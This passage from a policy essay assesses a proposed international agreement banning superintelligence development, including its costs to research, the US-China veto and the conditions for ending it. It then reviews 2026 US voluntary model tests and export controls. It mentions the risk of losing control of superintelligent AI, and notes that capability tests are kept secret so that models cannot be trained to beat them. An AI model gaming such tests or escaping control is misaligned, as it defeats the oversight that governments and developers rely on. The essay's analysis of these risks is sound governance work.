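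Mathematicians would keep the AI models they already have, but the agreement would freeze the models' help at the level it had reached, and the loss would grow over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI adds a tenth to what mathematicians achieve alone in the first year, and that this contribution doubles every year. Over five years, AI would add 3.1 years' worth of unaided progress. If the agreement froze the contribution at a tenth, AI would add only half a year's worth. Mathematics would then advance by 5.5 years' worth instead of 8.1, about a third less, and in the fifth year it would move at less than half the speed it would have reached without the freeze.

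The example probably overstates the loss, because people would learn to get more out of a frozen model. The draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting and other techniques that do not change a trained model, so teams could still combine many copies of an old model or give it better instructions. The commentary's proposal is stricter, because it would also restrict advances in the algorithms that run finished models. Specialised systems could also replace some of the lost help, as induced stem cells replaced some embryonic ones. However, a very strong specialised mathematics system might be useful for AI research, and officials would then have to decide whether it was still narrow.

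The loss of a general research tool is therefore likely to be the ban's largest drawback, greater than the paperwork or the disruption to chip owners. When American companies stopped ordering reactors, they burned coal instead and factories kept their electricity. Researchers have no comparable substitute for a tool that many fields use. Whether the ban is worth this loss depends on the danger. Someone who accepts the authors' 10 per cent chance of extinction should accept even a long slowdown in science to avoid it, but the case is much weaker for someone who thinks the risk is one in 10,000.

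The plan to let people keep existing models also assumes that using them does little to speed up AI research, which may no longer be true. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that the models available then did not obviously speed up research enough for their ordinary use to matter. They warned that if models could automate much of that research, governments would have to control how people used them as well as how companies trained them. Companies have since released much stronger models, so an agreement signed now might have to restrict what scientists ask existing models to do, which would extend the ban into everyday use.

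### Two governments with a veto

The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, which could act only by unanimous agreement. If waiting would be dangerous, the inspectorate's director could immediately change thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Lasting expansion of the restrictions would be harder than under a single authority, because either government could block it. Loosening them would also be harder, because both governments would have to agree to relax a rule they had accepted.

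The veto weakens enforcement too. A short-notice "challenge" inspection would need the agreement of the whole council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention no single country can do this, and in 1946 Baruch tried to prevent a similar problem by removing the veto. The proposal relies instead on each government's spies and on informants, to whom members would offer asylum.

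Smaller countries would have less protection. Members could refuse to sell chips to a country that did not join, impose sanctions, or attack a facility where people were trying to build superintelligence. The draft would allow force only in emergencies or after other measures had failed, and would require members to stop once the dangerous activity had ceased. Two rivals would run the arrangement and either could leave with 12 months' notice, so it is not a singleton, but they would have much of a world authority's power over other countries' use of this one technology.

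Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that gathers chips into a few places, watches training runs and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts some nuclear research. They would limit the new powers with narrow mandates, transparency and control by several countries.

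The comparison is fair if those are the only two futures. Someone who expects governments to regulate AI companies firmly without banning superintelligence would not accept it. The authors reject that option on the grounds that regulators do not know how to make superintelligence safe either. Their system is also far from Thiel's picture of an authority that monitors every keystroke, because its inspectors would mostly visit data centres. It would come much closer to that picture if the ban on research failed and home computers became dangerous.

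### When the limits would lift

The agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The proposal leaves the exact conditions open but includes several possible ones. Researchers would need a record of several years of solving problems in making AI share human aims, and experts would have to agree that the methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under worldwide monitoring would build the superintelligence.

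They add that leaders might want to wait for solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and instability between states. These are serious problems, but they go well beyond the danger of losing control of a machine. Each extra condition gives somebody a reason to prolong the ban after its original purpose has been met. Bostrom's worry that a pause might become a permanent ban therefore applies more strongly to a list like this than to a single test.

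The paper justifies the long wait by uncertainty about how much time is needed. A five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but it might not be enough, and leaders could still end a decades-long agreement early. According to the paper, AI is unlikely to shorten the wait by doing the safety research itself, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and systems strong enough to solve it might already be dangerous. But if safety researchers need more capable models to study, the ban would also slow the research that could allow it to be lifted.

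The draft provides for a conference every three years to review the agreement, where members could argue for ending it. The authors concede that keeping the agreement in force for as long as necessary may not be practical. Leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

MIRI's summary proposes a slower start, because no government is ready to sign the full text. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. After testing ways to verify limits together, they would negotiate binding ones and invite other countries to join. The early steps would restrict almost nobody, and would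 let governments learn how well verification works before relying on it. They would also create systems that make the later restrictions easier to add, just as buying the first cameras makes further surveillance easier for Volokh's city.

### A voluntary American test that came to work like a licence

The United States has meanwhile shown how quickly a mild arrangement for AI can become stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The government began to consider reviewing such models before release. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the government had no legal power to require these reviews, but that existing agencies could run voluntary tests.

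President Trump chose a voluntary approach in his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told officials to develop secret tests of models' hacking ability and to decide when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". It also stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a compulsory licence. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, concluded that courts would have blocked a compulsory scheme unless a statute supported it.

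Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to apply export controls to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the toned-down version for the public, barring every foreign national from them. Froman noted in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, a commentary from July, the company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

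On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general release. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to licensing. He says no single step created a licence, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its products will not treat the next request as optional. The organisation, a frequent critic of the president, also objects that secret rules would let him favour friends. It accepts, however, that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power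 to restrict a model, which courts could review.

The order's disclaimer did little to prevent the change, because officials already had export controls and could apply them by letter. Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued in October that the same controls could keep AI companies in line. Congress created this power to keep technology from foreign rivals, but it could become a general means of disciplining companies at home.

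The line between covered and uncovered models is also unclear. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen, an AI specialist at the council, considers defining this line the order's hardest task. The American test measures abilities directly, which the MIRI authors would have preferred, but officials keep it secret so that nobody can train a model to beat it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests secret and publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. This would reduce the chilling effect without weakening security much.

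Some experts already want the framework to cover more. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked officials to test not only for hacking but also for whether models can help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or speed up AI research. One of them wanted the government to examine models that companies use internally and never release. They have good reasons, since a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous even if it cannot hack. But under a secret framework with no statute behind it, officials could take on these tasks without anyone outside government knowing.

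The framework's effects have been limited so far. Two models were unavailable for under three weeks, and a third reached the public about 12 days late. The framework does not forbid research or training, and companies can keep developing a model while they wait to release it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) predicted that limits on release would slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A few weeks' delay would hardly do that, although companies might invest less if they could not predict when they would be allowed to sell their models. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal journal Lawfare on 13 October, pointed out that the unpublished rules left it unclear which models they covered and whether companies could still share them with foreign governments.
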